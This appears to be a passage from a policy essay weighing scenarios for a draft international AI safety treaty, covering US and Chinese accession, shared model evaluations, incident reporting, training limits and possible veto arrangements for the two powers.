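American pressure would also increase. This year Kazakhstan, which belongs to both powers' AI groupings, signed a data-centre deal involving Nvidia and worth up to $10 billion, Business Standard reports. To protect that deal, it might leave a treaty that Washington regarded as Chinese.

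The draft lets any state join, so the members could not avoid the problem by keeping China waiting, as the countries in the Pacific trade agreement have done since China applied in 2021. That openness would at least address a complaint in Chinese state media. The Global Times commentary *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* warns regional groups against setting "excessively high entry thresholds" that hold other countries back.

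The United States might also set up a rival forum. After UN talks on cyber security broke down in 2017, Russia sponsored one UN group and the United States backed another. Both groups endorsed the same voluntary norms in 2021, according to The Indian Express, so a rival forum would be wasteful but need not undo the treaty's standards.

#### The United States joins alone

The United States could hardly join before a new president takes office in January 2029, around the time a treaty opened in 2028 might be collecting its last ratifications. Apart from a working training limit, its joining would bring the largest immediate gain of the four outcomes. American companies make most frontier models, and the other parties would now receive reports of those companies' incidents within 72 hours. The companies would benefit too, because hospitals and ministries in every party could use their models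 once American evaluators had passed them.

That last benefit is also the main weakness, because clause 3 makes one party's pass count for all. This is sensible when the evaluators come from a country like Canada or the Netherlands, which has no large AI industry to protect. But an American administration that wanted faster approvals could cut its evaluators' staff or their access to models, and their passes would still count for every party. The draft should let any five parties demand a second test by another country's evaluators. The parties would have to use this right early, perhaps on a model that nobody seriously suspected, so that a later request would not look like an accusation.

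American membership might not outlast the president who agreed to it, so the parties should keep paying for their own evaluators, even though relying on American ones would be much cheaper.

China would lose little by waiting, because the training limit could not start without it. China could also tell countries such as Kenya and South Africa, which belong to its own AI organisation, that the treaty had become another American club. It might then demand changes before joining, which leads to the last outcome.

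#### Both offer to join if the text is rewritten

Scher and colleagues write that the two powers' strategic interests "must be accommodated" in any such deal, and that the deal would be more flexible if only a few governments were needed to change it. Washington and Beijing would probably ask for a similar arrangement, a small council in which each has a veto. They might also want to drop the testing rule and keep only a limit on training, which they could police between themselves.

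Clause 9 forbids the parties to bargain over reporting and testing, which would be a mistake if the two powers were offering a real training limit. In the ten-state example, restraint by the two large states supplied 20 of the 28 available units of benefit, and no group of middle powers should turn that down to protect its testing programme. A better version would let three-quarters of the parties change any clause, including Clause 3, but only if the change took effect on the day both powers accepted the training limit. Neither power could then win concessions on testing in return for a vague promise about training.

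The parties could offer the two powers a five-year exemption from stricter limits instead of a veto. This would address their fear of being outvoted without letting either power block decisions about everyone else. If both insisted on a full veto, the parties would have to decide whether the training limit was worth that concession. It probably would be if inspectors had already visited the largest American and Chinese sites, and probably not before.

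The talks themselves could do harm. The UN's expert group on cyber security, which included the main adversaries, first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, according to The Indian Express. If AI talks took half as long, companies could train several generations of models while governments discussed a limit. The parties should keep every existing duty in force during the talks, and end the talks after a year unless both powers have deposited their instruments. A request to pause testing as a gesture of goodwill would be a bad sign, because granting it could give the two powers what they wanted without their ever joining.
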